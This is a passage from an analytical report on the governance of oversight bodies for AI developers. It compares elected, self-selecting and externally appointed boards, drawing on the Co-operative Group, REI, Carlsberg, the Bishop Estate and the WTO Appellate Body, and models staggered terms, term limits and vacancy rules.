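A new member therefore needed at least five years to reach the Group board. Directors also had to keep their seats on the two lower bodies, so some faced an election every year. These rules were meant to keep out "carpetbaggers", people who join a mutual to profit from breaking it up, and to let voters get to know the candidates. The rules also deterred people with useful skills but little spare time. Myners found that the 15 lay directors came from a pool of only about 35 eligible people.

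Even within this small group, many seats went uncontested. In 2012 and 2013, three of the ten elections for regional seats on the Group board had only one candidate. Six of the fourteen regional board elections had no more candidates than seats, and two had too few to fill them, so elections can leave seats empty just as self-selection can.

In 2013 the Group's bank nearly collapsed. The Group had lost more than half of its net assets in five years, after buying the supermarket chain Somerfield and the building society Britannia. It asked Paul Myners, a former government minister and company chairman, to join the board and review how it worked.

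Myners concluded that most of the lay directors lacked the experience to oversee such a large business. In March 2014 he asked whether any of them could explain "cost of capital", roughly the return a business must earn to satisfy the people who fund it. He told MPs that nobody volunteered (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014). Directors complained that managers had not kept them informed, and one asked how they could have dismissed a chief executive who was reporting profits.

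The elections made the problem worse. They did not test candidates' business ability or fill gaps in the board's skills. Regional boards often told their directors how to vote, and directors facing re-election were under pressure to disown unpopular decisions.

Myners had quarrelled with his fellow directors and resigned from the board before finishing the review, so he was not a detached observer. But Christopher Kelly, who investigated the bank separately, reached a similar conclusion, and Birchall (2014), a scholar of cooperatives, also put much of the blame on governance. Myners acknowledged to MPs that boards full of experienced executives fail too. The case is good evidence that elections do not supply expertise, but weaker evidence that expert directors would have prevented the losses.

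It is also a poor test of mass democracy, because only about one member in 10,000 could vote for the Group board. A wider vote might have produced more contested elections, but voters would still have needed a way to tell which candidates could oversee a bank.

### What replaced it

To fix a failing elected board, Myners proposed a system closer to self-selection, with the members' vote as a check. A committee of three independent directors and two members' representatives would choose candidates with the right skills, and every member could then vote on them. A council of about fifty members, including roughly ten employees, would question the board and defend the cooperative's values.

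Ordinary members would have lost their reserved seats. John Thanassoulis, a business school professor, objected that independent directors would then be "almost unassailable" (University of Warwick's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*).

The Group ended up with a compromise that combines independent directors, a members' council and some directors elected by members. The council's motions are only advisory (Co-operative Group, 2026). Members elected two directors in 2024 and two more in 2025. At the annual meeting in May 2026, the three directors on the ballot each won between 90% and 94% of the vote, and the number of members voting rose by more than half from the year before (Co-operative Group's *Co-op Member-Owners Make Their Voices Heard as Part of Today’s AGM* (2026)).

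One of those three was Kate Allum, the interim chief executive. Members had re-elected her as one of their own directors in 2024 (Co-operative Group, 2024). Elections therefore don't stop an overseer from becoming an executive, as Cuéllar did at Anthropic. But the cooperative's members could vote on whether Allum should sit on the board in her new role.

The compromise has lasted, and the Group is still a large business, with annual revenue of more than £11 billion. The new board structure may be only part of the reason, because new managers had begun the rescue before Myners finished his review.

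### What REI's members could reject

REI's members used their veto to reject all three of the board's candidates. In autumn 2024 the union that represents some of REI's workers had proposed Tefere Gebre of Greenpeace USA and Shemona Moreno, who runs a climate group in Seattle, as candidates. They collected more than 10,000 signatures of support, according to Co-op News' *REI members reject all three board candidates in election*. The board left both off the ballot and offered three candidates of its own for three seats.

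The union urged members to withhold their votes. Many were also angry that REI had endorsed Donald Trump's nominee for interior secretary, who supported drilling on public land. On 8 May 2025, REI's chair confirmed that all three candidates, two of them sitting directors, had lost (Carr, 2025, *REI Co-op Board of Directors Announces 2025 Election Results*).

REI did not publish the vote totals. *REI Co-op members reject company board picks after union campaign* (Sanford, 2025) reports that the union counted more than 115,000 members who had voted through a link on its website. That is about 0.5% of REI's 25 million members, though not all are eligible to vote. When turnout is this low, a small organised group can defeat a board that most members may have no opinion about.

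According to GearJunkie's list of directors, the veto cut REI's board from ten directors to seven, below the minimum of ten in the 2022 bylaws. The seven could still act because REI's quorum depends on the number of directors in office. Only three seats had been up for election. If every elected seat had been up at once, the same campaign could have left only the chief executive, who holds a seat automatically.

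On 24 September the remaining directors appointed three retail and finance executives, including a former chief operating officer of Nike. The directors took four and a half months to fill the seats, less time than Anthropic's Trust has taken to fill any of its vacancies. But the new directors will not stand for election by members until 2028 (Carr, 2025, *REI Co-op Board of Directors Introduces New Members*). Under the 2022 bylaws, they should have served only until the next annual meeting. A later, undated version, *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Recreational Equipment, Inc*, gives the board more freedom.

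| | 2022 bylaws | Later bylaws |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest permitted board | 10 directors | 3 directors |
| A sitting director whom members reject | Loses the seat | May stay for up to 90 days |
| Who fills the seat? | The other directors | The other directors |
| How long the appointee serves | Until the next annual meeting | The rest of the three-year term |

REI's directors can change the bylaws by a two-thirds vote without asking the members. They probably changed them after the election, since GearJunkie still reported in May that members would vote on any appointee at the next annual election. KNKX's *REI appoints new board directors after contentious spring election* (2025) quotes one member as saying that REI had "essentially invalidated the last board election".

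The vote did influence the REI board's later choices. The directors did not reappoint the losing candidates, and they began looking for someone with experience in areas such as protecting public land. Their candidates for the next election included Rose Marcario, a former head of the clothing company Patagonia, and Chuck Sams, a former director of the National Park Service who had nominated himself (REI, 2025). According to REI (2026), both won in February 2026, along with a sitting director. There were again three candidates for three seats. Members could push the board towards different people, but they could not pick those people themselves.

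### Who would vote at an AI developer?

Staff are the best-informed electorate because they know the technology and can often judge the candidates. They also have a strong reason to vote. Directors they elected might also learn of problems that managers had not reported, which would have helped OpenAI's former board.

However, many employees own shares. If an engineer holds $2 million of stock and the board approves a delay that cuts the share price by 10%, the engineer loses $200,000, while the benefits go mostly to other people. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 unless Altman returned. Whether or not money was their main motive, such a threat could make an elected board wary of defying them. Managers also hire the voters, and employees who distrust the company may leave before the next election.

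The cooperatives were wary of staff control even without this temptation. The Co-operative Group feared that employees might "engineer a takeover", so it limited them to a third of each area committee and regional board and to four seats on the Group board. REI bars every employee except its president from serving as a director. These rules are not evidence of how a board with a staff majority would behave. At an AI developer, one or two staff seats would give the board inside knowledge without giving shareholding employees control.

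Users of an AI model would probably vote much as the customers of cooperatives do, in small numbers and usually for the board's candidates. The directors they elect may also bring users' own interests to the board. One Co-operative Group director told Myners that some directors wanted a dividend, some wanted low prices and "some want free range chickens". Users may want a cheap, capable model soon, but the board's mandate also covers people who never use it.

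Outsiders could also swing such an election by paying for extra accounts. Suppose 10 million users can vote, 5% of them do, and they favour the safer candidate by 60% to 40%, a lead of 100,000 votes. REI's 2022 bylaws required members to spend only $10 a year to keep their vote. At that price, an investor, a rival company or a foreign government could reverse the result with just over 100,000 extra accounts, for about $1 million. Stricter membership rules would make this harder, but the Co-operative Group's long qualifying periods show how such rules can also shrink the pool of candidates.

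The public is the electorate that best fits the mandates of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both refer to humanity. But a worldwide election would be hard to hold, and a national one would leave out most of the people affected. Most voters would know even less about the candidates than a cooperative's customers do, so they would depend on whoever drew up the shortlist. If the sitting board drew it up, voters would mostly ratify the board's choices.

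Members of scientific societies could judge technical candidates better than users or the public, and most would own no shares in the company. The nearest parallel is the five directors whom independent cooperative societies elected to the Co-operative Group's board. They had more business experience than the lay directors, but their societies bought goods through the Group and sometimes competed with it. Scientists whose laboratories rely on an AI developer's money or computing power would have a similar conflict of interest.

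A scientific electorate would also tend to choose scientists, but the board needs people who understand national security and public policy too. Such an electorate therefore seems better suited to filling one or two seats for AI safety specialists than to electing a whole board. A society's leaders could instead appoint these specialists, which would avoid a campaign but give the choice to fewer people.

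## Do staggered terms, term limits and minimum-size rules help?

A board that chooses its own members can still bind itself with rules on term length and minimum size. The most useful rules shorten the time a seat stays empty. Staggered terms and term limits address narrower problems, and a minimum size does little unless falling below it triggers a consequence.

### Staggered terms

On a five-seat board with staggered five-year terms, one term ends each year, so the board never has to replace most of its members at once. By contrast, many members of Meta's Oversight Board will reach their nine-year limit together in spring 2029.

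Staggering spreads out the dates when terms expire, but it doesn't prevent members from resigning together after a quarrel. In the earlier vacancy model, clustered departures raised the share of time a five-seat board spent with fewer than three members from about 8% to 13%. Staggered terms could at best undo that increase. Terms also stay staggered only if a member who replaces someone leaving early serves just the rest of the old term. If each newcomer starts a fresh five-year term, the end dates soon become random, and several can fall in the same year.

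The main drawback of staggered terms is that a bad board takes longer to correct. When a company's directors serve three-year terms in three groups, shareholders need two annual elections to replace a majority. A self-selecting board has no outside voters, so only its members can correct it, and staggered terms give them only one chance a year.

The order in which terms end can also decide who wins on a divided board, as it did at the Tata Trusts. Suppose a board is split three to two and members don't vote on their own renewal. If a minority member's term ends first, the majority votes that member out by three to one and appoints an ally, giving it a four-to-one lead. If a majority member's term ends first, the others split two to two, so the renewal fails and the board is deadlocked.

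A clause would prevent this accident if it kept the outgoing member in office, with a vote on the successor, until the successor took office. The clause needs a time limit, because otherwise a member could stay for years by blocking every candidate. REI's later bylaws, for example, let a director whom members have rejected stay for up to 90 days.

### What companies' experience shows

Most research on staggered terms is about whether they raise or lower the value of American companies. The usual measure is Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets.

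*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with staggered boards were worth less. *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2014) found the same when it compared different companies. But when it followed the same companies over time, it found that value rose after a company staggered its board and fell after it returned to annual elections. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon) then found no significant effect.

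| Study | Companies and years | Estimated effect on Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bebchuk and Cohen | The S&P 500 and other large companies, 1995 to 2002 | About 17% lower |
| Cremers and colleagues, 2014 draft | A broad sample, 1978 to 2011 | 3.7% higher; a cumulative rise of 7.4% over the four years after the change |
| Amihud and colleagues | Up to 2,961 companies, 1990 to 2013 | Not significant |

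In the version they published in 2017, Cremers, Litov and Sepe matched 3,076 companies from 1978 to 2015 and found results in the same direction as the draft's.

Cremers and his co-authors think earlier researchers confused cause and effect, because companies with a low value were more likely to stagger their boards in the first place, perhaps to avoid a cheap takeover. Bebchuk and Cohen had anticipated this objection. NBER's *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), a summary of their working paper, reports that companies with staggered boards still had lower values after Bebchuk and Cohen adjusted for each company's value in 1990.

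A 1990 change in Massachusetts law provides a cleaner test. It made staggered boards the default for companies incorporated there and made it difficult to opt out. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) reports that these companies then gained more value than companies of similar size in the same industries elsewhere. This supports staggering, though the evidence comes from one state over a few years.

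Amihud and colleagues showed that both results are fragile. The negative effect disappeared once they accounted for other protections against takeovers, such as "golden parachutes" (large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover). The positive effect disappeared when they split their data into two periods. Each period contains fewer companies that changed their boards, so this test might miss a modest effect. But an average loss of 17% now looks unlikely, and staggered terms probably help some companies and harm others.

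None of these studies measures whether a board protects a public mandate. A more relevant question for an oversight body is whether a staggered board still dismisses a failing chief executive. Cremers and colleagues found that staggered boards were no less likely to do so than other boards, although an earlier study with a smaller sample had suggested that they were less likely.

Studies also disagree about whether staggered terms do more harm when outsiders cannot remove them, as is the case on self-selecting boards. About 10% of the staggered boards in Bebchuk and Cohen's data were set up by bylaws that shareholders could change, and NBER reports that these boards did not show the same link with low company value. This suggests that the harm came from protection that shareholders could not remove, and that boards outsiders cannot vote on at all may face the same problem. However, Cremers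 and his co-authors found no difference between staggered boards that shareholders could undo and those they could not.

### Anthropic's plan for its company board

Anthropic intends to stagger its board of directors once the founders' special share is gone. KSL reports that the directors will then split into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. This may be many years away, because the share lasts while at least three of the seven founders remain.

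The plan's staggered terms go against a trend among large public companies. Harvard's Shareholder Rights Project, which Bebchuk started, asked 129 S&P 500 companies to give up staggered terms, and 121 did, according to Amihud and colleagues.

A board of seven would probably divide into groups of three, two and two. As long as the Trust elects four of the seven, investors cannot elect a majority, so staggering adds little protection against them. Staggering would matter more if the Trust's special share disappeared. An investor who wanted control would then have to win two annual elections, which would give the directors about a year between the elections to find an alternative.

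Staggering could also slow the Trust down. If new trustees decided that the directors their predecessors chose had grown too close to management, they might have to wait three years to replace the last of them. But Anthropic says in its prospectus that the Trust can generally remove its directors as well as elect them. If the Trust keeps that power, it will not have to wait for terms to end, and the staggered board will mainly hold back investors.

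### One-year terms or one long term?

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but also one who dissents. With four trustees in office, two can deny a colleague the majority needed for renewal.

The others would not have to give a reason, either. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". There is no sign that anyone forced them out, but the company could have used the same words if someone had.

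A trustee on one-year terms must win four renewal votes to serve five years. If speaking out against the majority creates a 10% risk of losing each vote, the chance of winning all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Trustees who want to stay might therefore keep quiet, and nobody outside the board would notice.

A single long term removes this pressure. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve staggered fourteen-year terms and cannot serve again after a full one, so no president can influence them by offering or withholding reappointment. But with long terms, an oversight board cannot easily remove a poor choice. It needs a short list of grounds for removal, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest or repeated absence, and someone other than the member's rivals should judge whether those grounds apply.

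Long terms do not make people stay. If each member leaves at a rate of 0.4 a year, close to the Trust's record, about 14% would complete a five-year term. A single term of about five years still seems better than annual renewal for a board overseeing an AI developer, because it protects the members who do stay.

### Term limits

A term limit forces a board to replace members who would otherwise stay indefinitely, which creates more vacancies. The table shows the share of seats empty in the vacancy model when each seat takes nine months to fill, both at turnover close to the Trust's and at the rate among British charity trustees.

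| Limit on service | 0.4 departures a year per member | 0.14 departures a year per member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 10% |
| Nine years | 24% | 13% |
| Six years | 25% | 16% |
| Three years | 30% | 23% |

A nine-year limit would hardly affect a body like the Trust, because fewer than 3% of its members would serve that long. On a typical charity board, about 28% of members would reach the limit, and the number of empty seats would rise by a third.

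The board can avoid the extra vacancies because it knows years ahead when a limited term will end. If it always elects the successor before that date, the share of empty seats in the model returns to what it was without a limit. A rule requiring the board to start its search early, perhaps nine months before the term ends, would therefore be useful.

A term limit also has to take effect without a vote, or the board may ignore it, as Hershey's did. The rule should vacate the seat on a fixed date and count all of a member's service, including partial terms and any return after a break.

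A less obvious drawback of limiting directors' terms but not the chief executive's is that it removes the independent directors who joined before the chief executive. In Coles, Daniel and Naveen's study, these directors seemed to monitor most closely. At OpenAI, a nine-year limit would force out the last such director, Adam D'Angelo, in April 2027.

Term limits therefore suit a board like Hershey's, whose members stayed too long, better than they suit either of the AI overseers. A long limit might become useful at OpenAI if the directors appointed since 2023 stay indefinitely.

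### What should happen when a board is too small?

Many boards have a minimum size, but often nothing happens when they fall below it. REI's board, for example, kept operating after it fell below its minimum in 2025.

A minimum can have five kinds of consequence. They differ mainly in who might still gain by leaving the seat empty.

| Consequence | What happens if the seat stays empty | Who might still prefer delay |
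|---|---|---|
| Filling deadline | The board breaks its own rules | Anyone who gains from the vacancy, if nobody can enforce the deadline |
| Freeze on the overseers' powers | The overseers cannot act | The company's managers |
| Freeze on the company's major decisions | The company cannot act | Overseers who want to stop it |
| Transfer of the appointment | Someone else fills the seat | A faction that expects to like the outsider's choice |
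| Reserve list | The next person on the list takes the seat | A faction that likes the next name |

**A deadline for filling vacant seats** makes delay harder because everyone can see when a search has taken too long. But a deadline alone can be enforced only through embarrassment or a lawsuit, and few people can sue a self-selecting board.

A minimum-size rule that freezes a board's powers until enough seats are filled is harder to ignore, but it can give anyone who gains from paralysis a reason to block appointments. Suppose a trust cannot elect or remove directors while it has fewer than four of its five trustees. A chief executive who fears dismissal would be safer with two seats empty. If two of the three remaining trustees supported the chief executive, they could keep the freeze in place by refusing every candidate.

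A minimum-size rule could instead bar the company from releasing a major model while the trust has too few trustees. Managers would then want the seats filled quickly, but trustees who opposed a release could block it without winning a vote, by rejecting candidates.

Such a freeze may also be too severe to last. A freeze on Anthropic's major model releases whenever its Trust had fewer than four members would have covered 22 of the Trust's first 39 months. The company would surely have pressed the trustees to accept almost anyone as a new trustee, or asked its stockholders to change the rule.

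Any freeze also has to specify which decisions it covers. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. A freeze on "board decisions" might therefore not stop the company from releasing one.

Vacancies can favour one side even without a formal freeze. In late October 2026, Anthropic's board had six directors and one empty seat, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Preferred shareholders had elected one of the six, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The vacancy left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders, and Dario Amodei could break a tie under the rules that loops described earlier that month.

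**Transferring the appointment** to an outsider after a deadline makes leaving a seat empty less attractive. Suppose a board has two equal factions, and each values winning control at +1, losing it at −2 and keeping the seat empty at 0. A newcomer who is equally likely to join either side is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, to each faction, so both prefer the vacancy. If an outsider will fill the seat after 90 days with someone equally unpredictable, waiting is also worth −0.5, and neither faction gains by refusing to appoint someone now.

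Having an outsider fill a seat when the board misses its deadline works only if both sides consider the outsider neutral. Say a faction gains 1 if the outsider picks its ally and loses 2 otherwise. If it sees a 70% chance of its ally being picked, it values waiting at 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or +0.1, so it will let the deadline pass.

Anthropic already has a limited way to transfer decisions about its company board from the Trust to employees. One of the four directors the Trust elects holds a "designated" seat. When the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, as 凤凰网 explains.

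The transfer happens if the company objects, though, not if the trustees delay, and the arrangement as reported doesn't require the Trust to fill the seat. The arrangement also gives Daniela Amodei, who sits on the committee, a say in whether the trustees keep their choice, and many of the employees who would then vote are shareholders. The rule could stop the Trust from appointing someone unsuitable, but it could also weaken the Trust in a dispute over its fourth seat, which gives it a majority.

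**A reserve list** consists of people who have agreed to serve and passed a conflict-of-interest check. Board members draw it up before they know whose seat will fall vacant, so it is harder for them to tell which faction a given candidate will help. The board also finishes its search and vetting before it needs a new member.

Lists of candidates go out of date as good candidates take other jobs or accept money from an AI company. If they do so at the same rate as sitting members, 0.4 a year, each has a 67% chance of still being available after one year. With three candidates, the chance that at least one is available is 96% after one year and 83% after two, so a list of three that the board renews every January should usually work. The board may have to pay candidates a small retainer, since it is asking them to avoid conflicts of interest for a job they may never get.

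### Faster replacement or more seats?

The table uses the vacancy model to compare some of these remedies. It assumes that members leave at a rate of 0.4 a year unless it gives another figure. "Too few members" means fewer than three on a board of five and fewer than four on a board of seven.

| Seats | Time to fill a seat | Every seat filled | Too few members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nine months | 27% of the time | 8.4% of the time |
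| 5 | Nine months, with half the turnover | 50% | 1.8% |
| 5 | Three months | 62% | 0.7% |
| 5 | One month | 85% | 0.03% |
| 7 | Nine months | 16% | 5.4% |
| 7 | Three months | 51% | 0.2% |

Filling vacancies in three months instead of nine does far more to maintain a quorum than expanding the board from five seats to seven. A seven-member board can lose more people before it stops working, but it also needs more of them for a quorum and has to find about 2.2 new members a year instead of 1.5. If it kept a quorum of three, it would lack a quorum only 0.9% of the time, but two members, a majority of that quorum, could then make decisions for the whole board.

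Faster replacement still helps when members leave in clusters. In the clustered case described earlier, filling vacancies in three months cuts the share of time the board has too few members from 13% to under 2%.

A three-month deadline for filling a seat is ambitious. Anthropic's Trust has never filled one in less than about six months, and REI's directors took four and a half. A board that starts looking only after a member leaves may meet the deadline by choosing the most familiar candidate, which encourages drift. This is the strongest reason to combine a deadline with a reserve list.

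### A sample clause

The following clause is for a five-seat body that can halt a model's release. "The appointer" is an outside person or institution that the founding documents name.

1. Members serve a single term of five years, and one term ends each year. Someone who fills a vacancy serves the rest of the old term, and may then serve one full term if the first part lasted less than two years.
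2. Every January the members adopt a ranked list of three reserve candidates, by at least four votes. If they fail to agree, the appointer writes the list.
3. The members elect a successor before a term ends, and within 90 days of any other vacancy. An election takes three votes.
4. If they miss the date, the first reserve candidate who is available and free of conflicts takes the seat. If none is, the appointer fills it within 60 days.
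5. While any seat is empty, a tied vote on halting a release halts it until the seat is filled. The members may not waive or reduce any of the body's powers during that time.
6. Changing this clause or the number of seats takes four votes, a full board and the appointer's consent.

Suppose a company's managers want to weaken its five-member oversight board. Two members usually support the managers, two usually oppose them and one is undecided. The company offers the undecided member a well-paid job. The member accepts and leaves the board, and the remaining four are evenly split.

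The managers' two allies now reject every candidate, hoping to keep the seat empty. The clause prevents them from doing so indefinitely by giving the seat to the first reserve candidate after 90 days. The two allies could not have packed the reserve list on their own, because approving it took four votes.

The managers might then try to disqualify the reserve candidates by offering them consulting contracts. All three would have to accept, and even then the appointer would fill the seat within another 60 days. The vacancy would therefore last about five months at most.

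Five months is long enough to release a dangerous model, so the rule on ties matters. If the two opponents vote to halt a release, the release waits until the new member arrives. The opponents could abuse this rule by rejecting candidates themselves, but they would gain only the same five months. The allies' last option is to abolish the empty seat, but that would take four votes and they have two. It would also require a full board and the appointer's consent.

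The clause does much less against a firm majority. Suppose the managers win over three members instead of two. Those three can elect an ally each time a term ends, without causing a vacancy or missing a deadline. If nobody leaves early and the terms end in random order, they will hold all five seats after four years on average, whereas with one-year terms they could hold all five after one year.

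## Should an outside body appoint the members?

An outside appointing body can fill seats that a board's own members neglect or fight over, but the board then depends on that body. The arrangement has worked well at the Carlsberg Foundation, where a learned academy elects the board, but it ended in scandal in Hawaii. Governments have left a trade tribunal with no members and reduced an American privacy watchdog to a single member. For AI developers, spreading a few seats among several institutions looks safer than letting one institution fill them all.

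### Four ways to involve an outsider

| The outsider's role | Decay | Deadlock | Drift | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names every member | Prevents it, if the outsider acts promptly | Ends fights over new members | Stops members choosing people like themselves | Whoever controls the outsider controls the board |
| Names some members | Keeps those seats filled | May add a tie-breaking vote | Can keep a field of expertise on the board | The outsider's members may form a faction |
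| Confirms the board's choices | Can make it worse | No help | Can stop unsuitable appointments | The outsider can block everyone |
| Acts only after a missed deadline | Limits it | Ends a stalemate over a new member | Little help against a firm majority | A faction may wait for a friendlier choice |

Even one reserved seat can greatly reduce drift. In the earlier model of a five-member board, members recruit from the fields already on the board, so a board that loses its last AI safety researcher never gains another. Suppose an academy always fills one seat with such a researcher. Whenever another seat opens, at least one of the four remaining members is a researcher, so the newcomer has at least a 25% chance of being one too. A board whose only researcher holds the reserved seat would gain a second after four such replacements on average. Researchers would eventually hold every seat, so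 a board whose mandate covers several fields needs reserved seats in more than one of them.

Requiring an outside body to confirm each choice would leave seats empty for longer. In the earlier vacancy model, a three-month review of each choice would raise the share of empty seats from 23% to 29%. If the body's silence for a month counted as consent, the share would rise only to 25%.

### A brewery's board elected by scientists

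In 1876 the Danish brewer J.C. Jacobsen asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to choose five professors to run his new Carlsberg Foundation. He thought scientists were best suited to look after it and that the academy was the only Danish institution free of "non-scientific motives and influences", according to the foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024). The academy still elects all five. At the end of 2024 the foundation held about 30% of Carlsberg's shares and 77% of the votes, according to its *Asset management & investments* (2025).

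About 375 members of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters can vote and stand in its elections. Under the academy's statutes (2022), candidates explain in writing why they are standing and answer members' questions, and the members vote by secret ballot at least two weeks later. A winner needs more than half of the votes. If nobody gets that, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and the members vote again. They settle a persistent tie by drawing lots, so an election cannot end in deadlock.

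The foundation's rules make vacancies predictable. Members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and must retire after 15 years or in the year they turn 70 (Carlsberg Foundation, 2025). A member who replaces someone mid-term serves only the rest of that term. The academy can therefore elect successors in advance. In October 2021 it chose the astrophysicist Jens Hjorth for a seat that opened the following January, according to the Niels Bohr Institute's *Professor Jens Hjorth joins the board of directors of the Carlsberg foundation*. In May 2024 it elected Daniel Otzen, a nanoscience professor, more than seven months before the start of his five-year term, which runs to the end of 2029.

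An academy that elects only professors can supply scientific judgement, but a body that oversees a company may need other skills too. For about fifty years, all five professors also sat on the board of the listed brewing company. The Carlsberg Foundation (2021) decided that from 2023 only two would do so, because the company's board needed more industry knowledge and global business experience. The change also left Carlsberg with two shared directors, and Danish foundation-owned companies have been most profitable with one or two.

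The academy is not completely independent of the foundation either. The foundation must give it a grant each year, and the foundation's board decides how much. The academy in turn approves the board members' pay. This arrangement could make the academy reluctant to replace a board that gives it generous grants. An AI developer's oversight body would create the same problem if it funded the body that appoints its members.

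Outside election does not remove self-selection entirely either, because academy members elect new academy members. But several hundred scholars change more slowly than a board of five and are harder for one faction to win over. The academy must also consent to any change in the foundation's charter. The charter has still been amended, including in 2013, when the foundation's minimum required stake was reduced to one carrying 51% of the votes.

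### Hawaii's judges and the Bishop Estate

Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a Hawaiian princess, died in 1884 and left her estate to support the Kamehameha Schools, which educate Native Hawaiians. Her will called for five trustees and asked the justices of the Hawaiian supreme court to fill any vacancy by majority vote. The justices did so for more than a century.

The justices also ruled on their own power to appoint trustees. A probate judge once ruled that they had lost this power and named a trustee himself. The justices heard the appeal, held that they made these appointments as private individuals, and installed their own choice. A federal appeals court later supported them, but the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Making it all pono a work in progress* (2007) calls the justices' role an obvious conflict of interest.

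The justices, though outside the estate, owed their positions to politicians. By 1994 Governor John Waihee had appointed all five. He was nearing the end of his last term, and a seat on the estate's board would have paid him ten times his salary, according to an extract from *Broken Trust* in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006). The Garden Island reports that trustees at one point earned around $1 million a year, and that critics alleged justices and legislators traded favours over the seats. Waihee was not a trustee when the board fell in 1999, so the suspicion about him is not evidence of a deal.

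In August 1997 a newspaper essay, also called "Broken Trust", attacked how the estate was run and the justices' role in it. The justices replied in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1997) that they were following the princess's express instructions, and called the suggestion of other motives "reckless speculation". Four months later, four of the five justices gave up the power to appoint trustees, according to Matsubara's *Masters Report on the Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure* (1999). They wanted Hawaiian organisations to design a new process. Robert Klein, the fifth justice, called handing the choice to the probate court a "leap of blind faith", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees of Hawaii's Wealthiest Charity Make Changes to Quell Criticism*.

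In May 1999 a judge removed four trustees and accepted the resignation of the fifth. The federal tax agency had threatened to end the $8 billion trust's tax exemption unless they left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scandal-Beset Hawaiian Charity's Trustees Exit*. Randall Roth, who co-wrote the essay, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the corruption started with the way the justices chose trustees. The selection method is probably part of the explanation, but pay of $1 million a year would have made the seats highly desirable no matter who appointed the trustees.

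Since January 2000 the probate court has used a longer process. It appoints a screening committee of at least seven people, who advertise the vacancy, interview candidates and publish the names of three finalists for public comment. The judge then investigates independently and chooses one. Kamehameha Schools' *The Court's Trustee Selection Process* adds that the judge can reject all three for good cause and ask for more names.

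The Circuit Court of the First Circuit, State of Hawaiʻi, had run this process eleven times by February 2025, when it reviewed the rules, according to its *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (2025). The sitting trustees asked for fifteen-year terms and for trustees and other people connected with the schools to have more say in the selection. In Kamehameha Schools' *Trustees Response to Special Masters Report on the Trustees Petition for Review* (2024), they said they were disappointed that the court's advisers had rejected many of these ideas. The court kept the limit at two five-year terms and barred trustees and the chief executive from the screening committee. It has also refused to reappoint at least one trustee who wanted to stay. A self-selecting board would probably have given its members more of what they wanted.

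Trustees have been hard to find under the new process. In 2021 a search failed and the committee had to start again, according to Civil Beat's *Kamehameha Schools Is Struggling To Replace An Outgoing Trustee* (2021). In 2025 the court began requiring trustees to give a year's notice of a coming vacancy, instead of six months.

### How one government emptied a tribunal

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. The WTO fills the body's seven seats by consensus, so any one member government can block an appointment. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States began blocking replacements for Appellate Body members who retired. Joe Biden's administration did not reverse this, as Howse recounts in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

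The WTO has not guaranteed a binding appeal since 11 December 2019, according to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). All seven seats on its Appellate Body are now empty. Kanth reports in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026) that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a request from 130 members to fill them.

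The American government justifies its veto partly by accusing the tribunal of judicial overreach, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. In this report's terms, the government was trying to stop the tribunal's drift but caused its complete decay. The veto let the government punish the tribunal without persuading anyone else that the complaint was right.

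A government that blocks appointments can also gain from the empty seats. In February 2026 the United States lost a case over tax credits and appealed to the tribunal it was keeping empty, as Kanth reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). Nobody can hear the appeal, so the case remains unresolved. If an outsider had to confirm every new member of an AI oversight board, a company that could influence the outsider could similarly avoid supervision by getting appointments blocked.

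### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board often ran short of members even before 2025. In 2011 the Senate had not acted on Barack Obama's two nominees, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that two members would be too few for a quorum anyway. By March 2017 only one part-time member remained, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

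In January 2025 the board had four members, one more than it needed for a quorum. The Trump administration dismissed the three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. They had received emails giving them two days to resign, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

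In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firing of Democratic members of a US intelligence and privacy oversight board was illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). He wrote that an unlimited power of removal would make members "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. An appeals court suspended the ruling in July because the law creating the board did not clearly limit the president's power to remove members. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one.

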